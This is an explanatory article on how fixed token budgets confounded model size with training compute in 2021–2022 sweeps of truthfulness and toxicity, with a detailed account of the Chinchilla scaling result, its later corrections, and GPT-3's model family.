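# Parameter count, training tokens and compute in the model-size comparisons of 2021–2022

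## What a model-size sweep varies and what it holds fixed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The network computes each prediction by multiplying and adding many numbers, and the numbers that training adjusts are called parameters. In pretraining, the main stage of training, developers run a very large amount of text through the network and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The pretraining loss is the average error in predicting the next token, so a lower loss is better.

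Three quantities describe the scale of a pretraining run. The parameter count, N, is the usual measure of model size. Training tokens, D, is the number of tokens the model processes during pretraining. Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) the run takes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) varied all three in transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and found that the loss falls as a power law in each one, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For instance, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

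In 2021 and 2022, several groups ran the same behavioural evaluation on every model in a family whose members differed in parameter count, then plotted the score against size. This is a model-size sweep, and the change in score from the small models to the large ones is the size trend. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) reported in *TruthfulQA* that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that behaviour on their alignment evaluations tended to improve as models grew. In most families of that period, however, every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so a size trend shows only how the score changes with parameter count when training tokens are held fixed.

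### What the scores measure

An alignment metric is meant to measure wanted or unwanted behaviour rather than general skill. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, from health to conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would answer them falsely because of a common misconception. People judge whether each of the model's answers avoids asserting a falsehood. In a multiple-choice version, a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to true and false reference answers.

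In the judged version, a refusal to comment counts as truthful, so a model can score well by giving vague or irrelevant replies. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately and found that it rose with model size while truthfulness fell.

The usual test for toxicity comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web text and had each model continue every opening 25 times. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Researchers report the highest score for each opening, averaged across openings, and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above.

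Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity classifiers such as Perspective overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with their own judgments on 100 passages generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, compared with 0.83 on human-written documents.

### Compute is parameters times tokens

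The three quantities are not independent. To push one token forward through a transformer takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter, costs about twice as much. That makes 6N operations for every training token, and over a whole run:

C ≈ 6ND

The approximation is good enough for the argument that follows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations term by term for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The approximation assumes that every token passes through every weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so 6ND overstates the compute if N is the total parameter count.

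Papers also differ a little in what they count as N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layers, which turn vocabulary entries and positions into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The difference is small for large models.

Scaling studies work on logarithmic axes, because the models span several powers of ten. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

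log C ≈ log 6 + log N + log D

In a fixed-token sweep, every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, so log D is constant and log C equals log N plus a constant. Replotting the scores against log C instead of log N therefore shifts every point sideways by the same distance and leaves the slope unchanged. Because the two variables are collinear, no statistical method applied to those scores can determine which one is responsible for the slope.

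Tokens per parameter, D/N, measures how fully a model of a given size has trained. It also changes in a fixed-token sweep, falling tenfold for every tenfold rise in N. At 200 billion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 200 tokens per parameter and a model with 100 billion gets two. The 2022 estimate of the compute-optimal ratio is about 20, so the small model is well above it and the large one is severely undertrained. For the same compute as the large model, a smaller model trained on more tokens would reach a lower loss.

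Researchers at the time knew about the overlap. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed skills that appear in large models and are absent from small ones. They plotted performance against compute and then against parameters. The curves had similar shapes, which they attributed to most model families having scaled compute roughly in proportion to parameters. They did not plot performance against dataset size, because many families use a fixed number of training examples at every model size. They advised treating emergence as "a function of many correlated variables".

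The same design had already caused problems in research on loss. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that Kaplan and colleagues had trained all their models on the same number of tokens with the same learning-rate schedule, so they could not model how either affects the loss.

### Two sweeps of the same models

A small model of the score makes the problem concrete. Let y be any alignment metric, and suppose that it depends on parameters and tokens separately:

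y = a + b·log N + c·log D

With logarithms to base 10, b is the change in the score for a tenfold increase in parameters at constant tokens, and c is the change for a tenfold increase in tokens at constant parameters. In a fixed-token sweep the last term is constant, so the score's trend with model size is b.

In a compute-optimal sweep, training tokens (D) grow in proportion to parameters (N). A tenfold increase in N therefore comes with a tenfold increase in D, and the size trend is b + c, the sum of the parameter and token effects.

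If c is zero, the two designs give the same trend. If c has the same sign as b, the trends have the same direction but differ in steepness. If c has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than b, the trends run in opposite directions. In an invented example, b is +2 points and c is −3 points on a score where higher is better, and a is set so that a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens scores 50.

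| Sweep | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-token | 1 billion | 200 billion | 200 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 48 |
| Fixed-token | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²² | 50 |
| Fixed-token | 100 billion | 200 billion | 2 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 52 |
| Compute-optimal | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 51 |
| Compute-optimal | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²² | 50 |
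| Compute-optimal | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 49 |

One team reports a gain of 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters and another reports a loss of 1 point. Neither has made a mistake, and the same equation generated both sets of scores. In a design between these two, where tokens grow as the two-thirds power of parameters, the two effects cancel and a third team reports that size makes no difference.

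The slopes still differ when compute is on the horizontal axis. In this example, the slope per tenfold increase in compute is +2 for the fixed-token family and −0.5 for the compute-optimal family, in which a tenfold increase in parameters requires a hundredfold increase in compute. For a single model of fixed size trained for longer, the slope is −3. The effect of compute therefore depends on whether it is used for more parameters, more training tokens or both.

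### The case for a fixed token budget

It would be easy to conclude that fixed-token sweeps were bad experiments, and I don't think that follows.

Experimenters normally isolate a cause by varying one thing and holding the rest constant, and a fixed-token sweep does this with parameters. Its estimate of b is a fair measure of how a larger network changes the score at that token budget. By the same standard, the compute-optimal sweep is a less clean design, since it changes parameters and training tokens together and measures only the sum of their effects.

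The question was also practical. Hoffmann and colleagues note that many large models of the period were trained on about 300 billion tokens. A developer who planned to keep to that number of tokens and build a bigger network needed to know b and had little use for b + c.

The disagreement is partly about what should count as "the same training". The equation can be rewritten in terms of tokens per parameter:

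y = a + (b + c)·log N + c·log(D/N)

The size effect is b if equal training means that each model has processed the same text, and b + c if it means equal tokens per parameter. Under the second definition, the +2 in the fixed-token family is the sum of −1 from size and +3 from having fewer tokens per parameter. The scores fit both descriptions equally well. Reporting b can mislead readers who take it as a claim about large models in general.

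### What one token budget leaves open

The most immediate problem with holding training tokens fixed is that the trend can't be attributed to either parameters or compute. If parameters drive it, a model of the same size trained on ten times the tokens should score the same. If compute drives it, the score should rise by 2 points. In the toy case the score actually falls by 3 points, which can't be inferred from models that were all trained on the same number of tokens.

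Lin and colleagues explained their result by arguing that web text repeats popular misconceptions, so a model that learns its training text better should reproduce more of them. A model can learn its text better by having more parameters or by training on more tokens, since both lower the loss. The explanation therefore implies something about c as well as b, but a fixed-token sweep tests only what it implies about b.

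Forecasts have the same gap. Extending the fixed-token line in the table to a model with 1 trillion parameters gives 54. If the developer also raises the tokens to 20 trillion, to keep 20 per parameter, the equation gives 48, which equals the value for the smallest model in the original fixed-token family and is below the values for all the others. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that performance reaches diminishing returns when either N or D stays fixed while the other grows, so there was reason to expect developers to eventually raise both.

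The slope measured at one fixed token budget may not hold at another. The equation so far assumes that a tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points regardless of how many tokens the models process. Adding an interaction term, e·log N·log D, removes that assumption. The slope at a budget D₀ is then b + e·log D₀, and a sweep at that budget alone gives only this sum, so it can't separate b from e.

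In the toy case, suppose each tenfold increase in tokens takes 1 point off the size trend. The trend is then +2 at 200 billion tokens, +1 at 2 trillion and zero at 20 trillion, but the three fixed-token scores in the table don't change. Such interactions do occur in real models. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, regressed accuracy on log parameters, log tokens and their interaction. On both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, they found that larger models lose more accuracy as training goes on.

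Comparing a fixed-token model family from one paper with a family from another paper that used a different token budget usually means changing the corpus too, and that can be enough to change the result. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes four sizes of BERT, an older type of language model, each in three versions with different pretraining text. Gender stereotypes appeared to decrease with size on CC-100-EN, a corpus of web text, but rose slightly with size on another of the corpora. A second bias measure, based on sentiment, generally rose with size on all three. The corpus didn't reverse every trend, but reversing one is reason enough to distrust a comparison that changes corpus and token budget together.

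The tool used to measure toxicity also changes, because Perspective's operators retrain it, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023, and the number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the stored outputs of models on HELM, a public benchmark. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th to 23rd place on the share of toxic outputs, although its text was unchanged. Changes this large can hide a trend of a few points across model sizes.

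To estimate b, c and the interaction, a researcher needs a crossed design, with several model sizes each trained at the same several token counts, using one corpus and one scorer throughout. This requires at least four models, two sizes at two token counts each. Saving and scoring checkpoints, which are copies of each model partway through its run, takes less compute than training every model separately. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that a checkpoint is an imperfect substitute, because when the learning-rate schedule is set for a much longer run, the loss at an early checkpoint is higher than that of a model whose schedule ended at the same token count.

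## The 2022 compute-optimal result

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind varied parameters and tokens separately, as a crossed design requires, but they measured pretraining loss rather than behaviour. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each, to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more text. They concluded that both should increase in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the largest models of the time had fewer than two.

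### Why token counts stayed near 300 billion

Kaplan and colleagues had studied the same question two years earlier. They found that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach any given loss, and concluded that the way to reach a low loss with the least compute is to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levels off. Their best parameter count, N, grew with compute, C, as C^0.73. Since C is roughly 6ND, the number of training tokens, D, grew as C^0.27.

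With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens, so tokens per parameter would drop to about a third. Most of the extra tokens would go into larger batches. The number of parameter updates, which have to happen one after another, would grow with compute C only as C^0.03, or about 7%.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and most of the large models that followed stayed close to that figure while their parameter counts grew. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to Kaplan and colleagues' advice and to developers copying GPT-3's setup. Their paper lists five of the largest dense models (in which every token passes through every weight) alongside their own, Chinchilla. The last column here gives the number of training tokens per parameter.

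| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

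Some developers favored parameters over tokens even more than the earlier scaling advice recommended. By the 6ND formula, MT-NLG took about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute (C). If training tokens had grown as C^0.27, it would have used roughly 390 billion, but it used 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of about that size needs 11 trillion tokens for compute-optimal training.

### Three ways to find the best split

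One method uses the lower envelope of many training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, running each size four times with token counts spanning a factor of 16. Each run gives a curve of loss against the compute used so far, C. At each of 1,500 compute values, they picked the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameter count N and training tokens D. Power laws fitted to these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

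"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tests its estimate of the best model size against Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 estimate by comparing two models, each trained with 10²¹ FLOPs. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the 2020 estimate implies, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the paper's own estimate. The smaller model was trained on about 60 billion tokens, against 35 billion for the larger one, and finished with the lower loss.

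"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" uses equal-compute (IsoFLOP) profiles, which compare models of different sizes trained with the same compute. It reports profiles for nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with each model trained on as many tokens as its budget allowed. At each budget, the final loss plotted against model size forms a valley, because the smallest models are limited by their size and the largest are trained on too few tokens. The paper fits a parabola to each valley and takes its lowest point as the best size. Across budgets, the best parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the corresponding token count as compute to the power 0.51. The same procedure gives exponents of 0.50 and 0.50 on C4, a corpus of web text, and 0.53 and 0.47 on code from GitHub.

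The remaining method fits a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, which shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, which shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

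The best split for a budget C follows from the formula with a little calculus. Since C ≈ 6ND, a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens, and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls for a 1% increase in parameters, and the right side does the same for a 1% increase in tokens. Both increases cost the same compute, so the split is best when they help equally. Solving for N and D:

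N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponents depend only on α and β. If α and β were equal, parameters and tokens would both grow as the square root of compute. Because β is smaller, the token term falls more slowly, so tokens have to grow somewhat faster than parameters. The exponents are 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

The methods agree closely on how fast model size and training tokens should grow with compute, and less closely on the best model size for a given budget. The last column below gives the best size for Gopher's training budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. The 61 billion figure is an interpolation between the budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues list.

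| Method | Parameters | Tokens | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-curve envelope | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
| Equal-compute profiles | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | about 61 billion |
| Fitted loss formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |

Gopher has 280 billion parameters, at least four times the optimum estimated by each method. Hoffmann and colleagues put the optimum between 40 and 70 billion and tested the upper end by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

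This test covers a single pair of large models, and DeepMind changed the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and the mix of training text between the two. The claim of equal compute is also approximate. The figure of 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher comes from DeepMind's earlier paper on that model, while Hoffmann and colleagues' more detailed count gives 6.3 × 10²³ and 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³. Neither problem is large enough to explain why a model a quarter of the size did better so consistently.

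### Losses read partway through a schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually start with a high rate and lower it along a cosine curve, so that updates are small by the end of the run. If a run's schedule covers 130 billion tokens, its updates are still large at 10 billion, so a checkpoint taken then has a higher loss than a model of the same size whose schedule ended at 10 billion tokens.

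Hoffmann and colleagues tested learning-rate schedules up to five times longer than the training run. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than about 25% longer than the run, so in their own study they matched each schedule to the token count of its run.

Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule, about 131 billion tokens, for nearly all of their models. At small budgets the best run is short, so inflated early losses would make short runs look worse than they are and shift the apparent optimum towards smaller models trained on more tokens. This distortion would fade at larger budgets, making the fitted line for N too steep. The explanation was reasonable, but Hoffmann and colleagues hadn't tested whether the schedule changed the exponent.

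### Where the disagreement with Kaplan came from

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did test it, in a study of more than 900 training runs. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They began by imitating Kaplan and colleagues' setup and then changed one feature at a time. Kaplan and colleagues' own runs had given an exponent of 0.88, which a correction for batch size lowered to 0.73, so the imitation should land near 0.88. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a web corpus:

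| Setup | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer added to the compute count | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup scaled to model size | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the network's final state into a score for every vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when counting compute. This omitted around 10% of the compute in a large model but around 90% in the smallest models, so small models appeared to need much less compute than they did.

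Warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same 3,000 warmup steps, about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models would have reached their best point before warmup ended, so they had to train on more tokens than they otherwise needed. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count.

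Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought essential, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser for each model size lowered it to 0.50 with a constant learning rate. On a second corpus, OpenWebText2, the same changes lowered the exponent from 0.86 to 0.52.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. It generated synthetic training curves from the fitted loss formula for 20 model sizes in the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, and counted only the non-embedding parameters, as they had done. Fitting a power law to these curves gave exponents of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants. So the 2022 formula gives nearly the same exponent as the 2020 work when the parameter counting and scale match. In real models, embeddings make up half of all parameters at around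 10 million non-embedding parameters and a negligible share at large sizes. In a small experiment that supported the calculation, five models under 5 million parameters gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Using several decay schedules per model instead of one raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite of what Hoffmann and colleagues had expected.

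*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes the gap mainly to the parameter count, but in Porian and colleagues' runs, adding the output layer closes only about 0.13 of a gap of 0.34. Porian and colleagues' breakdown is better supported because they used real models of up to 901 million parameters. Both accounts support an exponent near 0.5, and in both the schedule is a minor factor.

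Although the exponent hardly depends on the schedule, the loss does. Porian and colleagues found that a cosine decay lowers the loss substantially, including at the larger scales they tested, so the caution about checkpoints still holds.

### Corrections to the fitted formula

In 2022, the fitted formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters, while the other methods gave more than 60 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Hoffmann and colleagues hadn't released their losses, so the team at Epoch AI, a research institute, recovered 245 data points from a published scatter plot, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They then set aside five outliers and refitted the same formula.

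| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Refitted | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The paper contained two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because D is so large. They also averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which led the fitting program to stop before it reached the best constants. They later confirmed the fitting mistake.

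The early stop also explains why the original paper gave an oddly narrow range for the exponent for N, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. They estimated the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refitted one about 20. With the new constants, the formula for N_opt gives a best size of about 72 billion parameters at Gopher's budget, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly Chinchilla's configuration. The low end of the 40 to 70 billion range was therefore largely due to the fitting error, and the size Hoffmann and colleagues chose was better than their own formula suggested.

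The reconstruction recovered only part of the original data, and the colour scale gives each loss only to within about 0.01. But the refitted formula agrees with the envelope and the equal-compute profiles, unlike the original formula.

The refitted constants can also be used to estimate how much compute Gopher wasted by being so large. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, its predicted loss above the floor E is about 0.05 from limited size and 0.13 from limited training, so most of the loss that more compute could remove came from a lack of tokens. A run that split compute optimally between parameters and tokens would reach the same predicted loss with about half the compute. Smaller errors in size waste disproportionately less, because loss changes little near the best size. By the same formula, a model at twice the best size wastes only about 16% of its compute. These figures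 are rough because they extrapolate from a fit on models below about 16 billion parameters to much larger ones.

### Two further tests of the ratio

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the 2022 study's parameter counts from the published layer sizes with a standard formula. Their counts differed from the reported ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. They refitted the loss formula with each set of counts, and with a third set that nearly matches the reported one, and the compute-optimal ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter.

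Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see how the result would change. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the best ratio but keeps it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model is worse, because the best ratio then changes as compute grows. Leaving out the embedding layers is roughly this second kind of error, because it affects small models much more than large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues used Besiroglu and colleagues' fitting code, so their work tests how sensitive the result is but isn't an independent replication.

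The equal-compute method has a bias too. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the loss curve isn't exactly a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, one side is steeper than the other, so a fitted parabola's lowest point is slightly off the real minimum. In noise-free simulations the shift is the same proportion at every budget, so the exponents are correct but the intercept, which sets the actual number of tokens, is wrong. The error in the intercept is about 4% with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and model sizes from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times it.

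The parabola method does worse in real experiments, because researchers often try model sizes that are not centred on the optimum. Using data from Meta's Llama 3, Czech and colleagues found that the method overestimated the best token count by about 60% compared with fitting the loss formula directly. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, that would waste 6.5% of the compute. On Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the waste was 37.9%, or 12.5% after filtering out unsuitable runs.

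The 37.9% applies to Czech and colleagues' refit at Chinchilla's scale, not to the equal-compute estimate that Hoffmann and colleagues published. That estimate, around 61 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, is close to the 72 billion that the corrected formula gives, so the method's answer in 2022 was about right even though the method is fragile.

### What this means for the older sweeps

No plausible correction to the 2022 result would change the conclusion that GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG were undertrained. At a fixed compute budget, a 60% error in the best token count also moves the best parameter count by the same factor in the opposite direction, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes by a factor of about 2.6. It would then be between about 8 and 51 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had 1.7, Gopher 1.1 and MT-NLG 0.5.

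At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 billion tokens is the right amount for a model of about 15 billion parameters. In a family trained on that many tokens, models above roughly that size are undertrained and smaller ones are not. Because the ratio is uncertain, the threshold could be anywhere between roughly 6 and 38 billion parameters. It is therefore safer to call the largest models in such a family undertrained than to say whether a particular mid-sized model is.

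The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek which found that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. The 2022 experiments covered only training runs that went through the corpus at most about once. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that, at very high compute, the best model size grows more slowly than a power law implies. Czech and colleagues note that developers of small and medium-sized models now often deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

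Any reanalysis of an old sweep with the loss formula should use the refitted constants. At 300 billion tokens, the loss due to limited training is 0.22 with the original unrounded constants and 0.13 with the refitted ones. The floor E is higher with the refitted constants, so the total loss barely changes, but its division between size and tokens changes a great deal.

All of these fits use pretraining loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also scored Gopher and Chinchilla for truthfulness, gender bias and toxicity, but did not use those scores to fit the exponents. In the notation of the previous section, the 2022 result shows that c is large when y is loss. It does not determine the size or sign of c when y is a truthfulness or toxicity score.

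## GPT-3: eight sizes on 300 billion tokens each

Two of the size trends reported in 2021, for truthfulness and toxicity, came from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The name GPT-3 usually means the model with 175 billion parameters, but Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, also trained seven smaller models and gave all eight the same 300 billion tokens. They did this to compare how well models of different sizes pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily with size. The compute column here is 6ND.

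| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2,400 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 350 million | 857 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 760 million | 395 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 1.3 billion | 231 | 2.3 × 10²¹ |
| 2.7 billion | 111 | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| 6.7 billion | 45 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 13 billion | 23 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 175 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |

The five smallest models were trained on more than five times the 2022 estimate of about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 6.7 and 13 billion parameter models are within the uncertainty of the estimate. Only the 175 billion parameter model is far below it, at about a twelfth. If undertraining bends a trend in this family, the bend has to appear between the two largest models, whose parameter counts differ by a factor of 13.

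The GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, but their batch sizes and learning rates varied with model size. Brown and colleagues used batches of half a million tokens for the three smallest models and 2 million for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the smallest models got 600,000 parameter updates and the larger one got 150,000. They also lowered the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁴ at 125 million parameters to 1 × 10⁻⁴ at 13 billion. These are ordinary tuning choices, but b, the size effect at constant tokens, includes any effect they had.

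### How the predicted loss divides

In the 2022 loss formula, models trained on the same number of tokens have the same token term, so only the size term changes. This table gives both terms for GPT-3, first with Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants and then with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted ones.

| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Size term, 125 million | 0.73 | 0.74 |
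| Size term, 350 million | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Size term, 760 million | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Size term, 1.3 billion | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Size term, 2.7 billion | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Size term, 6.7 billion | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Size term, 13 billion | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Size term, 175 billion | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Token term, every size | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The rounded constants in the main text of the 2022 paper give a token term of 0.25 and change the size terms by at most about 0.01.

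The refit barely changes the size terms but cuts the token term by 40%, so fewer of the models look short of tokens. With the original constants, the token term is larger than the size term above about 4 billion parameters, which includes the 6.7, 13 and 175 billion models. With the refitted constants, the crossover is at about 17 billion, so only the 175 billion model has a larger token term, though the two terms are nearly equal at 13 billion.

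Limited training accounts for most of the 175-billion-parameter model's predicted loss above the floor, 69% with the refitted constants and 78% with the original ones. With the refitted constants, 1% more tokens would lower its loss about 2.3 times as much as 1% more parameters.

The formula can also predict losses for a hypothetical family in which each GPT-3 size gets 20 tokens per parameter. The 13 billion parameter model would hardly change, because it would get 260 billion tokens, close to the 300 billion it had. The 175 billion model would get 3.5 trillion tokens, and its token term would fall from 0.13 to 0.05. The 1.3 billion model would get 26 billion tokens, and its token term would rise to 0.32. Between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, the predicted loss would fall by 0.54, compared with 0.27 in the real family.

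Training every size on the same number of tokens therefore halves the predicted improvement in loss over that range. These numbers show the shape of the curve, not GPT-3's actual losses, because the fit used a different corpus and included no model near 175 billion parameters. But a behaviour that depends on how well a model has learned its training text probably changes less with size in GPT-3 than in a compute-optimal family.

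### Truthfulness in four families

Lin and colleagues tested four of the GPT-3 sizes on TruthfulQA, along with models from three other families. GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open models built on GPT-3's design, GPT-2 is GPT-3's predecessor, and UnifiedQA is a question-answering system based on Google's T5. In the table, "true" and "informative" are the percentages of answers that human judges put in each category. The last column gives the average truth score, from 0 to 1, for the 380 questions that Lin and colleagues did not first test on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

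| Family | Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Truth score, untested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 0.378 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 0.258 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 0.284 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 | 0.384 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 | 0.382 |
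| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 | 0.370 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 | 0.287 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 35.4 | 68.8 | 12.4 | 0.329 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 29.3 | 89.8 | 20.8 | 0.298 |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million | 58.0 | 49.2 | 8.0 | 0.423 |
| UnifiedQA | 220 million | 56.9 | 51.2 | 8.6 | 0.394 |
| UnifiedQA | 770 million | 49.7 | 62.3 | 12.2 | 0.362 |
| UnifiedQA | 2.8 billion | 54.0 | 64.5 | 19.1 | 0.375 |

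In every family, the largest model is less truthful than the smallest. A person who answered a sample of 250 questions scored 94%.

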